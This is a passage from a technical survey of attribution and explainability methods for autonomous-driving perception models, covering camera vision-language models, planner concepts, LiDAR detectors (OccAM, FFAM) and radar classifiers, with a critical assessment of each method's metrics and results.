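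Hiding an object is again the hard part. If the program blacks out the object's exact outline, the silhouette can still reveal what it is. A black rectangle hides the object completely but may also cover its neighbours. Goldshmidt therefore blacks out the rectangle and then restores any other objects inside it.

*Understanding what Vision-Language Models See in Traffic* (Goldshmidt, 2025) tests PixelSHAP on 250 street images. Annotators picked a random object in each image and wrote a question that requires looking at it. With GPT-4o, PixelSHAP gave that object the highest score in 63.8% of cases, compared with 43.1% for a version of RISE that masks whole objects and 38.4% for always choosing the largest object. With LLaVA, the weakest of the four models, PixelSHAP ranked the object first in 48.9% of cases.

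Like the pointing game, these percentages measure plausibility, so PixelSHAP's lower scores on LLaVA might reflect a fault in the method or one it correctly found in the model. The number of model runs PixelSHAP needs is also unclear, because *Understanding What Vision-Language Models See in Traffic* gives 100 to 300 runs for 10 to 15 objects in one place and two to three runs per object in another. With only two to three runs per object, PixelSHAP would test few combinations beyond the removal of single objects.

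PixelSHAP also explains the text a model writes, which may have little to do with where the car goes. Tang and colleagues show a scene in which another car cuts in and a driving model called Senna manoeuvres safely, but its written explanation gives low clearance under an overpass as the reason, although the overpass poses no such problem. An attribution for that sentence might correctly highlight the overpass without helping to explain the manoeuvre. The Shapley formula does not require text, however, so PixelSHAP could be turned into a planner attribution by using the negative distance between paths as v(S). This would require many more model runs than removing each object once.

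Whole objects may not be the right units, since a planner takes pixels as input and may rely on a shadow or a kerb that no detector labels. *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues, 2024) compares object-level and pixel-level explanations by masking the same area with each. For example, if the top three objects cover 23% of the image, the test for the pixel method masks its top 23% of pixels. The paper concludes that object-level explanations are more faithful and more convincing to people. However, the test probably favours the object method, because both mask objects' boxes.

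### Concepts inside the planner

An attribution over objects can show that the car ahead affected the plan, but not whether the planner treated it as an obstacle, a guide to the lane or a sign of a red light. Motzkus and Bernhard look for the answer in the planner's internal activations.

They studied two planners, GTRS and iPad, that score many candidate paths and choose the best. Just before scoring, each candidate is represented by a list of numbers *x*. A single number in this list can respond to several unrelated things. Motzkus and Bernhard therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites *x* as a sum of learned directions:

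x ≈ Dz

The columns of *D* are the directions, and *z* gives the amount of each. Training minimises ‖x − Dz‖² while limiting how many entries of *z* can be nonzero, to 64 of 256 in the version chosen for GTRS. Ideally, each direction corresponds to one concept, which is identified by looking at the scenes where the direction is most active and using LRP to trace that activity back to the camera pixels.

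They then replace a concept's value with its average over the dataset and measure how each of the planner's scores changes. This is occlusion applied to concepts instead of pixels. GTRS has separate scores for collisions, progress, lane keeping, obeying traffic lights and so on. Concepts for "car ahead" affected all of them, including the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to a correlation in the training data, where a close car in front often coincides with a junction or a traffic light. This looks like causal confusion, and it could matter when the car in front runs a red light. A heatmap for the traffic-light score might have highlighted the same car, but an engineer could easily have taken the highlight for stray attribution near the light.

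The analysis also separates what the planner detected from what it used. In one scene, a concept for yellow markings at left turns was strongly active, but it counted against the chosen path, which went straight. In iPad, removing the rear camera changed none of the concepts, and Motzkus and Bernhard found no measurable gradient from the planner's output to that camera. Yang and colleagues' Gini coefficient might have indicated that a camera was unused, but it doesn't identify which one.

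Heatmaps of individual concepts were often misleading. Some concepts may represent lighting or weather, which have no particular place in the image, and others may depend on the car's speed. In GTRS, the convolutional layers also produced high attribution in the centre of the image regardless of what was there. The traffic-light score is a problem for any attribution method because a high score indicates the absence of a violation. The score is highest when the scene contains no traffic light, and then there is nothing in the image to highlight. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that future planners score violations instead, so that a high output corresponds to something visible.

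Knowing the concepts also lets an engineer change the planner without retraining it. Motzkus and Bernhard switched off three concepts in GTRS, one that lowered several scores and two closely related to it. This raised the overall driving score on the NAVSIM benchmark from 0.496 to 0.593. Adding the autoencoder had lowered the score from 0.524, so the net gain over the original planner was 0.069. The score for staying on the drivable area rose from 0.746 to 0.875, but the score for progress fell from 0.638 to 0.538.

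The planner became more cautious, which raised its benchmark score. This is good evidence that the three concepts influence the path, but weaker evidence that they represent a mistake, since Motzkus and Bernhard chose them for their effect on the scores. Switching off other sets of three concepts with a similar influence would show whether the choice mattered. The method also requires full access to the planner, and someone has to name the concepts by looking at examples, which allows the same wishful interpretation as a heatmap does.

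## LiDAR point clouds

A LiDAR detector outputs boxes much as a camera detector does, except that each box has three dimensions and a heading. An engineer can ask the same questions about both detectors, such as which parts of the input led to the report of a pedestrian at the kerb. Most explanation methods designed for images need changes before they can be used on LiDAR, because a point cloud stores the scene very differently from an image.

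### What breaks

Unlike the pixels in an image, the points in a point cloud have no fixed number or position. Integrated gradients gradually fade an image to black, but the same method moves every coordinate of a point cloud towards zero, which shrinks the scene instead of fading it. The result, with every point in the same place, isn't a neutral input either. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *InfoCons* that PointNet, an early point-cloud classifier, identified 1,024 points at a single position as a guitar with 99.2% certainty.

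This problem comes from the point cloud format, not from LiDAR itself. *Immersive Explainability* (2025) explains a robot whose network receives LiDAR data as a fixed list of distances, one per direction, and a plain gradient works there. A positive score for one direction means that more open space in that direction would make the robot drive faster.

Point density also falls with distance. On a surface facing the sensor, neighbouring rays land r × tan(α) apart, where r is the distance and α the angle between the rays. With rays 0.2 degrees apart, the gap is 3.5 cm at 10 metres and 17.5 cm at 50 metres. The gap grows both horizontally and vertically, so the number of points on the surface falls with the square of the distance, by a factor of 25 between 10 and 50 metres. According to *GACE* (2023), about 30% of the labelled pedestrians in the Waymo Open Dataset, a large public collection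 of drives, have fewer than 20 points. Deleting ten points from one of these pedestrians removes more than half of its points, while the same deletion hardly matters for a nearby car.

During preprocessing, many detectors round each point's coordinates to find its voxel. The gradient of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation can't measure how the output would change if a point crossed into the next voxel or disappeared.

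In *XC*, Gu, Abdelzad and Czarnecki (2022) explain PointPillars, a fast detector that groups points into vertical columns and computes a list of features for each column. Seen from above, the columns form a grid, so they apply integrated gradients to the grid as they would to an image, rather than to individual points. Each cell covers 16 by 16 cm of ground and 4 metres of height, so the resulting map can't separate a pedestrian's head from their feet. With the usual baseline of zero, empty cells also score exactly zero, even though empty space is evidence. Gu and colleagues point out that a car is mostly hollow in LiDAR data, while a pedestrian is usually full of points.

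An older method for classifiers approximates deletion by moving each point slightly towards the centre of the object. *OccAM's Laser* (Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues, 2022) objects that this suits only computer-drawn shapes, where the centre gives the model no information. In a real scan, by contrast, the points inside a car may include the driver, seen through the side window. Li and colleagues found that the older method highlights the corners of objects for networks with very different designs, which suggests that its maps reflect the method more than the network.

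### OccAM: removing random voxels

OccAM adapts D-RISE, the random-masking method for camera detectors, and like D-RISE needs only the detector's outputs. It works in four steps:

1. Divide the scene into voxels with 20 cm sides, after rotating and shifting the grid at random.
2. Keep or remove each voxel at random, with all its points.
3. Run the detector on the remaining points and compute the similarity between the target detection and the closest new one.
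4. Repeat this 3,000 times, and score each point by the average similarity over the runs that included it.

Removing voxels often hides a whole car door and leaves the rest intact, much as when one object blocks the view of another. Removing points one by one would almost never do this. The grid moves between runs, so neighbouring points sometimes fall into different voxels and can get different scores.

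The probability of keeping a voxel rises with its distance r from the sensor:

P(r) = λ / ρ(r)

Here ρ(r) is the average share of nearby voxels that contain any points at that distance, and λ is a constant that makes P equal to 0.15 at 25 metres. A car at 10 metres returns about 25 times as many points as a car at 50 metres but fills only about four times as many voxels, because many of its points share a voxel. Keeping each voxel with probability 0.1 for the near car and 0.4 for the far car would therefore leave both with about the same number of voxels. With one fixed probability, the detector might find the near car in every run and the far car in none, so the runs would not show which points matter for either car. Adjusting for distance allows one set of runs to explain every object in the scene.

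The similarity has separate factors for position, size and orientation:

s = c × max(1 − d, 0) × IoU × max(1 − |Δθ|, 0)

where c is the new detection's confidence, d is the distance between the two box centres in metres, and Δθ is the difference in heading in radians. The program computes the IoU after placing the boxes on top of each other with the same heading, so it compares only their sizes. If the class differs or the original boxes don't overlap, the similarity is zero.

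Suppose the detector still finds a car with confidence 0.8, but the box has moved by 0.2 metres, the sizes have an IoU of 0.9 and the heading is off by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees). The similarity is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.52. An engineer can also use one factor alone, for instance to explain only the car's heading.

With PointPillars, the 3,000 runs take about 50 seconds for a scene from KITTI, a widely used dataset recorded in and around Karlsruhe. Three hundred runs take 6 seconds and already show roughly which regions matter. The method is too slow to run on every frame of a drive but fast enough for studying a few failures.

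### What the detectors rely on

Schinagl and colleagues scaled the maps of all detected cars to the same size and averaged them, then did the same for pedestrians and cyclists. For cars, PointPillars relied heavily on licence plates, which reflect laser light strongly. Roof rails and the A-pillars (the posts beside the windscreen) also stood out in individual maps, while the doors mattered little. For pedestrians, the outline of the head and shoulders mattered most in every detector they tested.

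The same features explained some false detections. PointPillars misclassified a dumpster as a car, and the map highlighted the dumpster's top rear edge, which the detector had apparently treated as a roof rail. In another scene, the licence plate on a trailer was enough to cause a false detection.

SECOND, which uses voxels instead of columns, relied less on licence plates than PointPillars did. When the team retrained PointPillars without the reflected intensities, its maps shifted from the plates to the edges of the car. This is good evidence that PointPillars had relied on the plates' brightness, so it would be worth testing the detector on cars with dirty or missing plates. PointPillars relied little on A-pillars, SECOND relied on them more, and PV-RCNN, which uses both voxels and individual points, relied on them most. This may be because thin posts are hard to represent in coarse columns,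 though the three detectors also differ in other ways.

### Detections in empty boxes

To test their maps, Schinagl and colleagues deleted the points inside each detected box, starting with the highest-scored. Confidence and overlap fell faster than with random deletion, as they should if the scores are faithful. But neither fell to zero, even after they had deleted every point in the box. PointPillars still reported cars in some empty boxes, and the maps for those detections highlighted ground points around a distinctive gap.

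The gap occurs because laser light can't reach the ground underneath or behind a car, which leaves an empty "shadow" in the point cloud. *Shadow-Catcher* (2020) documents this by marking shadows by hand in real driving scenes, where objects and shadows regularly occur together. It also assumes that detectors ignore shadows and learn only from the points on the object, but the OccAM maps contradict this for PointPillars.

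Removing a car from a LiDAR point cloud takes more than deleting its points. If the car had not been there, the laser would have travelled on and returned points from the ground. If a program deletes the car's points and leaves the gap, the gap still shows that something blocked the laser, so it is reasonable for a detector to still report a car there. A better simulation of an empty road would calculate where each blocked ray would have landed and add those ground points.

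Relying on gaps in the point cloud could help a detector find a very dark car that returns few echoes. It could also cause false alarms where a puddle on an empty road reflects the laser away and leaves a gap. OccAM can reveal this reliance only indirectly, because it scores points and a gap contains none.

### FFAM: using the detector's own features

*FFAM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaces the thousands of runs with calculations on the detector's internal features. The method, called feature factorization activation map, starts from a layer that still stores features for three-dimensional voxels. Later layers usually flatten the scene into a view from above.

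The program first arranges the features in a matrix F, with one row per voxel, and approximates it as a product of two matrices without negative entries:

F ≈ HW

Each of the 64 rows of W is a "concept", a pattern of features that might correspond to a wheel or the edge of a roof. Each row of H gives the amounts of these concepts in one voxel, and FFAM adds them up, so a voxel that activates many concepts strongly gets a high score. The factorisation does not fix the scale of each concept, since doubling a concept in W and halving its amounts in H gives the same product but different scores.

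This first map is the same for every object in the scene. To explain one detection, the program adds up the absolute values of its position, size and confidence, and computes the gradient of that total with respect to the voxel features. It then multiplies the absolute size of the gradient at each voxel by the first map, so voxels that hardly affect the chosen box get values near zero. Taking absolute values removes the sign, so the map can't show whether a region raised or lowered the confidence. Because the total mixes metres with a probability, the gradient of one property at a time seems easier to interpret, and FFAM allows this too.

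FFAM's last step transfers the scores from the coarse voxels to the points. Each point gets a weighted average of the scores of up to 16 nearby occupied voxels, with closer voxels counting more. FFAM doesn't interpolate between neighbouring cells, as ordinary image enlargement does, because most neighbouring voxels are empty.

The FFAM maps for SECOND, averaged over KITTI, highlight the four corners of cars, except that the height of the bounding box depends mainly on points at the top. OccAM's average map for the same type of detector on the same dataset gives more weight to the roof in general. Both methods highlight the head and shoulders of pedestrians.

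The average maps of false detections look much like those of correct ones, so the detector seems to be finding similar patterns in the wrong places. False detections had about a third of the point density of correct ones, and Liu and colleagues suspect that sparse points and noise help cause them.

*Towards Explainable LiDAR Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation via Gradient Based Target Localization* (Kuriyal and Kumar, 2024) adapts Grad-CAM to two networks that label every point as road, car, vegetation and so on. The method scores how much each point contributes to the prediction.

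### Should the score stay inside the box?

Liu and colleagues compared FFAM with OccAM, Grad-CAM and ODAM, the gradient method for single detections in camera images. They used the detectors SECOND on KITTI and CenterPoint on Waymo. In this comparison, deletion and insertion track the overlap between the predicted and labelled boxes instead of the confidence.

| Method | Deletion, KITTI (lower is better) | Insertion, KITTI (higher is better) | Top point in box, KITTI | Share of total score in box, KITTI | Deletion, Waymo | Insertion, Waymo |
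|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.335 | 0.797 | 9.3% | 2.1% | 0.332 | 0.805 |
| OccAM | 0.286 | 0.863 | 94.6% | 2.3% | 0.562 | 0.871 |
| ODAM | 0.134 | 0.885 | 90.1% | 63.3% | 0.252 | 0.853 |
| FFAM | 0.071 | 0.907 | 99.1% | 66.4% | 0.095 | 0.897 |

FFAM leads on every measure. Its lead on deletion comes mostly from the gradient, which scores 0.082 on KITTI without the factorisation or the transfer to points. The differences are much smaller for pedestrians, where FFAM scores 0.098 and OccAM 0.146.

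OccAM's highest-scored point is nearly always inside the box, yet the box contains only 2.3% of the total score. Like RISE, OccAM gives even points with no influence a positive score, and this offset probably explains much of the low share. Suppose a scene has 20,000 points, of which 300 are on the car. If each point on the car scores 0.45 and every other point scores 0.30, the car's points total 135 out of 6,045, or 2.2%. Subtracting 0.30 from every score would raise the car's share to 100% without changing the order of the points. Liu and colleagues don't mention subtracting such an offset.

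A result from another field supports this explanation. In *Kinematic Causal Attribution*, Wang (2026) tested OccAM on three networks that recognise human actions in point-cloud video. On all three, 9.8% of OccAM's total score fell on the moving parts of the body, the same share as for random scores.

The offset can't explain OccAM's poor deletion scores, because deletion depends only on the order of the points. Its maps do seem noisier. They did worst on Waymo, where scenes contain more points and 3,000 random masks cover a smaller share of the possible combinations. Liu and colleagues kept OccAM's original settings, which were chosen on KITTI, so more masks might have helped.

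Even without the offset, the share of score inside the box would be a questionable measure. Like the pointing game, it penalises a faithful map when the detector relies on something outside the box, such as the ground around a gap.

FFAM's own tests suggest this happens. Adding the factorisation and the transfer to points raised the share inside the box from 57% to 66%, while insertion slipped from 0.909 to 0.907. Liu and colleagues suggest that the detector relies partly on nearby context, which the more compact maps leave out. They chose 64 concepts because that number scored best on the measures of how well the map fits the object, although 8 concepts scored slightly better on both deletion and insertion.

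The deletion test removes only points within two box diagonals of the object's centre, about 9 metres for an ordinary car. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that in one transformer-based detector, disturbances in distant points can spread through attention to the features of a real object. A test limited to 9 metres could miss this effect.

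The share of attribution inside the box can be useful for describing the detector, but not for grading the attribution map. Gu and colleagues used this share to separate correct detections from false ones on KITTI. Their best version, which counts cells with a clearly negative gradient, reached an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.72 for the number of points in the box and 0.97 for the detector's own class score. False detections thus tend to have more of their attribution outside the box, so a method that moves attribution inside the box hides a sign that the detection may be false.

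With integrated gradients, the zero baseline set the attributions of empty cells around the box to zero, so even false detections looked well focused. These heatmaps were neater but less useful than those from the plain gradient. For pedestrians, the average AUROC was 0.69 with integrated gradients and 0.88 with the plain gradient. Removing the factor that zeroes empty cells raised the integrated gradients result to 0.85.

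Liu and colleagues tested only objects that SECOND had located well, where a high share inside the box is easiest to defend as a standard. Others apply the same standard more loosely. *3DPillars* (2025) treats stronger activations inside its new detector's predicted boxes as a sign that the detector focuses on the right things. But like VisualBackProp's steering maps, activations alone don't show what affected the output.

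Insertion has a different weakness on point clouds, where even a random sample of points outlines the whole body. In Wang's tests, inserting points in random order therefore scored 0.920, better than nearly every explanation method. OccAM had the best insertion score, 0.953, but the worst deletion score of any explanation method, 0.853. The Waymo results are similar, with OccAM last on deletion and second on insertion. A comparison of LiDAR maps should therefore give more weight to deletion and include random order as a control, which Liu and colleagues don't report.

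### Adding up thousands of scenes

An attribution map for one car may depend on a passing cyclist or an unusual angle. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) looks for the general pattern by adding up integrated gradients across whole classes of objects. It uses 7,481 scenes from KITTI and 34,149 samples from nuScenes, and explains both PointPillars and SECOND.

The method starts from a baseline that places all of an object's points at the nearest corner of a region 1.5 times the size of the object's bounding box and leaves the background unchanged. It moves the points to their real positions in 25 steps and collects the gradients of the detection that best overlaps the region. It then turns every object to the same heading, divides it into a grid of 64 by 32 cells seen from above, and adds the scores cell by cell.

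For cars 5 to 8 metres ahead, most of the positive evidence lies along the edges of the box, and the centre has weaker or negative scores. The maps for PointPillars concentrate on the left corner, while those for SECOND form an L along two sides. The maps look alike across the two datasets, and those for the two detectors share many regions.

This could mean that both detectors depend on a small part of each car, or it could reflect where the LiDAR points are. A LiDAR sensor usually sees only one or two sides of a car, so the points also form an L. The method adds up the scores in each cell instead of averaging them per point, so a cell with many points can get a high total even if each one matters little. Dividing each total by the number of points in the cell would separate the two explanations. The agreement between the detectors is also weaker evidence because both receive points in the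 same places.

The baseline is also questionable because a car squeezed into one corner is still a dense cluster of points, and PointNet's guitar example shows that a network can treat such a cluster as meaningful. Standard integrated gradients also gives more weight to points that start far from the baseline, because the score includes the distance moved.

The view from above hides height, so these maps can't show whether the roof or the corners matter more. They also cover only cars at very short range, where points are plentiful. At 50 metres, a detector may have just a few points per car and rely on different ones. Integrated gradients is also slow, taking about 52 seconds in the team's timing test, roughly as long as OccAM.

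### Learned masks and moving objects

Li and colleagues speed up explanation by training a small network to do the masking. For each point, the network sets how much of the classifier's internal features to replace with noise. It is trained to replace as much as possible while the classifier still gives the right answer, so the points it preserves should be the ones that matter. After training, an explanation takes one run and about 0.01 seconds.

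Li and colleagues tested their method on computer-drawn objects with 1,024 points each by deleting the 500 highest-scored points. The classifier's accuracy fell to 73.5%, or to 63.7% when they recalculated the scores 20 times during the deletion. LIME with point deletion lowered accuracy to 45.2%, but needed 1,000 runs and 4.5 seconds per object. They warn that the larger drop may not mean a better explanation, since deleting points in certain places can produce shapes unlike anything in the training data. They also applied their method to objects that PointPillars had missed on KITTI, but only as an illustration.

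All of these methods explain a single sweep. A network that receives several sweeps could recognise a pedestrian by the shape of the legs or by how they swing, and a heatmap that highlights the legs does not show which. Wang separates the two by changing one region of the body at a time. The program can freeze the region in its first position, which removes its motion but keeps its shape, or shrink it to a single moving spot, which keeps only its motion. It can also do both.

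Suppose the network's confidence is 0.9 on the original, 0.5 with the legs frozen, 0.6 with the legs replaced by a moving spot and 0.1 with the legs replaced by a motionless spot. Motion adds 0.4 when the shape is present and 0.5 when it isn't, an average of 0.45. Shape adds 0.3 when there is motion and 0.4 when there isn't, an average of 0.35. These averages are the Shapley values of motion and shape, so they add up to 0.8, the whole drop from 0.9 to 0.1.

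Wang checked the method by training networks on pairs of classes that differed only in arm speed or only in arm thickness. With one type of network, motion accounted for 86% of the arm's importance when the classes differed in speed and 30% when they differed in thickness. With another type, the figures were 83% and 60%, so that network still responded to motion when only thickness mattered. The recordings show people in front of a depth camera, not traffic, but the same test would suit a pedestrian detector that uses several sweeps.

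Even a person standing still produces a different set of points in every LiDAR sweep, and the attribution may change as the points do. Wang sampled the same clips repeatedly and compared the attribution maps by rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order of points. The correlation was 0.92 for integrated gradients, 0.71 for deleting whole regions and 0.62 for the main version of the new method, although the network's prediction stayed the same 99% of the time. Averaging the maps from two samples raised the new method's correlation to 0.76. For a parked car or a waiting pedestrian, an engineer could average the maps from consecutive sweeps before drawing conclusions from individual points.

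## Radar signals

Researchers have published little attribution work on automotive radar, even in 2025 and 2026. The two most detailed studies explain networks that count people in an office and recognise human motions through a wall. They are relevant to driving mainly because they show the problems that radar adds, above all that people can't read the data.

### From echo to model input

A radar transmits chirps, pulses whose frequency rises steadily. While an echo travels back, the outgoing frequency keeps rising, so the difference between the two frequencies gives the distance. If the object moves between one chirp and the next, the phase of its echo changes, which gives its radial speed. The phase also differs between neighbouring antennas, which gives the angle. *Exploring Radar Data Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, Guan and colleagues, 2023) describes how software separates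 the three quantities with Fourier transforms. This produces a block of numbers whose axes are range, radial speed and angle. Most models receive a slice or a summary of it.

| Model input | What one cell or entry holds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Range-Doppler map | Energy at one distance and radial speed | Direction |
| Range-angle map | Energy at one distance and angle | Speed |
| Micro-Doppler spectrogram | Energy at one moment and radial speed | Position |
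| List of reflections | Position, radial speed and strength of one echo | Echoes below the detection threshold |

Radar measures range and speed precisely but angle only coarsely. A radar with a bandwidth of 850 MHz can separate objects 18 cm apart in range. If it measures for 16 milliseconds at 76.5 GHz, it can distinguish speeds that differ by 0.12 metres per second. With eight receiving antennas half a wavelength apart, its angular resolution is about 14 degrees. Two pedestrians both 40 metres ahead and moving at the same speed would have to be about 10 metres apart to appear separately.

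A micro-Doppler spectrogram shows how the speeds of an object's parts, such as a pedestrian's legs, change over time. According to *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (2023), cars, bicycles and pedestrians each produce distinctive patterns. But a spectrogram takes several seconds to record, and Ulrich, Gläser and Timm consider it unsuitable for traffic with many objects (*DEEPREFLECS*, 2020).

To produce a list of reflections, software compares each cell in the range-Doppler map with the average of its neighbours and keeps cells that exceed this average by a set factor. This step complicates attribution. Gradients can't pass through the all-or-nothing threshold, and masking can have side effects because a strong echo raises the threshold around it. If an engineer masks a truck in the map, the threshold falls, and a nearby pedestrian whose echo was previously too weak to detect may appear in the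 list. The change in the model's output then reflects both the missing truck and the new pedestrian.

### Why a radar heatmap is hard to check

A heatmap is harder to check on a range-Doppler map than on a photograph, where anyone can see whether it covers the pedestrian or the lamp post. On the range-Doppler map both are smudges, and intuition about them can be wrong. For example, the top of a rolling wheel moves forward at twice the speed of the car, while the point touching the road is stationary, so a car approaching at 50 km/h returns some energy at speeds up to 100 km/h. An assessor might dismiss a highlight at 90 km/h as noise, although it could be good evidence of a wheel.

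It is also hard to learn what a car normally looks like in radar data. Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier (2026), in *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar*, point out that the echo of the same object can vary considerably with small changes in viewing angle or distance. Echoes that bounce off other surfaces on the way make objects appear where there are none.

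A range-angle map is easier to check because a person can compare it with a camera image. *RLM* (2025), which trains a radar network on pairs of radar maps and text descriptions, shows the network's attention over the radar map next to a photograph and the labelled objects. The attention grid has 14 by 14 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels of the input. This comparison tests only whether the attention looks plausible. The photograph can also mislead, since radar sometimes detects objects that the camera can't see, so a highlight behind a parked van might be a real pedestrian.

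Combining many heatmaps can help when a single one is hard to interpret. *Explanation of Unintended Radiated Emission Classification via LIME* (2020) applied LIME to a network that identifies electronic devices from their stray radio signals, then combined the highlighted regions from many spectrograms of the same device. The researchers also noticed that multiplying a spectrogram by a constant changes how the software divides it into superpixels. Two engineers who scale the same radar map differently could therefore get different LIME heatmaps.

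### One heatmap for several kinds of map

In *Utilizing Explainable AI for improving the Performance of Neural Networks*, Sun, Servadei and colleagues (2022) trained a network to count from zero to eight people in an office. Its input is two range-Doppler maps. The macro map covers one short burst of chirps, and the micro map covers a longer period and so separates speeds more finely. Each cell holds a complex number, so the network receives the real and imaginary parts of each map as separate channels, four in total.

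Grad-CAM at the network's last convolutional layer, a grid of 8 by 8 cells, would produce one heatmap for both the macro and micro maps. One heatmap can serve a pixel's red, green and blue values because they describe the same spot, but the same row stands for different speeds in the macro and micro maps. The network also mixes the two maps repeatedly, so a bright cell could refer to either. An engineer could apply Grad-CAM before the first mixing step, but the result would not show what the network learns from combining the maps.

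SHAP scores the inputs themselves, so each channel gets a heatmap for every possible answer. Four channels and nine answers produce 36 heatmaps per input. All the scores are in the same unit, contribution to the output, so an engineer can add them up for each input map. If the macro channels add 0.5 to the output for "two people" and the micro channels subtract 0.1, the engineer can examine the macro map first.

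The split between real and imaginary parts means much less because it depends on the phase of the echo. At 76.5 GHz, moving an object by half a millimetre, less than a person moves when breathing, can shift its energy from the real part to the imaginary part. It seems sensible to add the heatmaps for the two parts before looking at them.

For models that combine radar with other sensors, *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) isolates the activations that come from the radar alone and computes Grad-CAM from them. This could separate radar evidence from camera evidence, but several radar maps that are input together would still share one heatmap.

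### Feeding attributions back into training

Sun and colleagues used SHAP to improve the network rather than to examine it. They trained the network on about 1.5 million frames from two radars, and it counted correctly in 65.81% of test frames. They then recorded more data, kept the frames the network miscounted, and added them to the training set in ten rounds of about 15,000 frames each.

Each added frame received a weight of 1 + Δw, so that harder frames had more influence. In one version,

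Δw = Σ (M̂ − M)

where M̂ is the SHAP value of a cell for the wrong answer, M is its value for the right answer, and the sum covers all cells and channels. If the network counted three people instead of two, the weight depends on how much more the frame supported "three". A second version uses only cells that supported the wrong answer and averages over them.

After the last round, accuracy was 3 percentage points higher than with equal weights in the detailed results, but 4 points higher in the abstract. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, both SHAP versions reached about 81.9%, compared with 79.0% for equal weights.

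The gain may have little to do with where the evidence was. SHAP values add up to the output minus its average, so the sum in the formula equals the difference between two outputs, adjusted by a constant for that pair of answers. The positions of the cells don't affect this sum. The second version does use positions, but on CIFAR-10 it did only 0.08 points better.

Sun and colleagues also tried weights based directly on the output probabilities, which did worse than SHAP. This could simply be because the SHAP weights differed in size from the others. Giving every added frame the same weight, and trying several values, would test this. *XD-RCDepth* (2025) also uses explanations in training, for a small network that estimates depth from radar and camera data.

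### The outline or the noise

*Motion Classification using Kinematically Sifted ACGAN-Synthesized Radar Micro-Doppler Signatures* (Erol, Gurbuz and Amin, 2020) includes saliency maps for networks that recognise eight human motions, such as walking, falling and sitting down, from micro-Doppler spectrograms. It was published before the work of Sun and colleagues, who describe theirs as the first use of explainable AI on networks with radar input.

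The training data came from 14 people in clear view of the radar, and the test data from a different person behind a plywood wall. Since 1,586 real spectrograms are few for a deep network, Erol and colleagues used a generative network to produce 40,000 synthetic ones. They compared the saliency maps of a classifier trained on synthetic spectrograms with those of one trained only on real measurements.

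The classifier trained on synthetic data gave most weight to the outline of the motion and ignored the surrounding noise. The other classifier gave weight to some of the noise and to isolated pixels. For a fall, it relied mainly on the highest speeds. This makes some sense because people fall fast, but a radar at 60 degrees to the direction of the fall measures only half the radial speed it would measure along that direction.

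This finding is useful because it suggests a specific weakness to test. The evidence is thin, though, as Erol and colleagues show only four spectrograms, and their accuracy comparison omits the classifier trained only on measurements. They could have tested directly whether that classifier relies on noise by replacing the background of each spectrogram with one from another recording and checking whether the classifier's answers changed.

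Their synthetic data also suggest a problem with masking. Of 5,000 synthetic walking spectrograms, 15% broke all three of their basic rules of motion, such as that the legs must reach higher speeds than the torso. After they removed synthetic spectrograms that differed too much from real ones, accuracy behind the wall rose from 82.5% to 93.2%. Masking random patches of a spectrogram can easily break such rules too. Blanking the torso's line leaves legs without a body, and a classifier's response to that may reveal little about how it recognises pedestrians.

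### Lists of reflections

A list of reflections avoids much of the difficulty because each entry has a physical meaning. The DeepReflecs network of Ulrich and colleagues classifies an object as a car, a pedestrian, a cyclist or a harmless item such as a drinks can. For each reflection, the network receives two position coordinates, the range, the radial speed and the radar cross-section, which measures in square metres how strongly the object reflects radar.

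SHAP could show that cross-section added 0.3 to the score for "car" while radial speed subtracted 0.1. An engineer can compare these values with what physics predicts without reading a heatmap. Cars reflect radar strongly, so a positive score for cross-section makes sense. In this dataset, the pedestrians and cyclists were crash-test dummies moving across the radar's line of sight, so their radial speed was low, and a large score for radial speed would be worth investigating. A high score for cross-section on a pedestrian might mean that the network had learned how dummies reflect radar rather than how people do.

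An engineer can also score a whole reflection by deleting it from the list and measuring how much the output changes, as with LiDAR points. But DeepReflecs keeps only the highest value of each learned feature across the list. If two reflections supply nearly the same highest value, deleting either one barely changes the output, so both appear unimportant, as the pedestrian's two legs do under occlusion.

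Individual features are harder to remove, because setting a radial speed to zero replaces it with another real measurement. LIME can also create unrealistic inputs when radar features are correlated, according to *Explainable AI for Radar Resource Management* (2025). That paper is not about driving and explains a model that allocates a radar's time.

The same feature may also enter a model in several places. *DRaGAN* (2026), a detector for automotive radar, links reflections into a graph. It uses radial speed to decide which reflections to link and to describe each reflection and link. An attribution method that changes the speed only in the description of a reflection would underestimate the importance of speed.

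*DeepHybrid* (Cozma, Morgan and colleagues, 2022) measured the value of radar cross-section by training separate networks with and without it. Averaged over four classes, accuracy was 84.2% with part of the radar spectrum alone, 61.4% with cross-section alone and 89.9% with both. Guessing would give 25%. Cross-section therefore adds 36.4 points over guessing when used alone and 5.7 points when added to the spectrum, so its Shapley value is the average, 21.05 points. The spectrum accounts for the remaining 43.85 points of the combined network's gain over guessing. These figures measure how informative each input is across the dataset, not how much the combined network relied on cross-section for a particular cyclist.

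Seifi, Sukianto and colleagues (2025), in *Complying with the EU AI Act*, show how to test feature scores without relying on visual judgement. Their network recognises hand gestures. Because they consider range-Doppler maps too hard to explain to users, they use range, speed, two angles and signal strength instead, and apply SHAP to tell users what was unusual about a gesture. To test these explanations, they recorded 24,000 gestures with known types of anomaly. The system correctly described 97.5% of the gestures it flagged as unusual. A similar test for vehicles could use recordings of cars with a known peculiarity, such as a covered wheel.

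### Checking against physics

Researchers can also check a detector's output against a physical model instead of by eye. Engert and colleagues take the box that a network predicts for a car and calculate which echoes a car in that position should produce, including those from its wheels. They rotate the box through a range of angles and keep the one whose expected echoes best match the measured ones. On 1,192 real frames, this reduced the average error in the car's heading from 3.50 to 2.84 degrees, and the share of frames with an error of at least 5 degrees from 23.7% to 15.9%.

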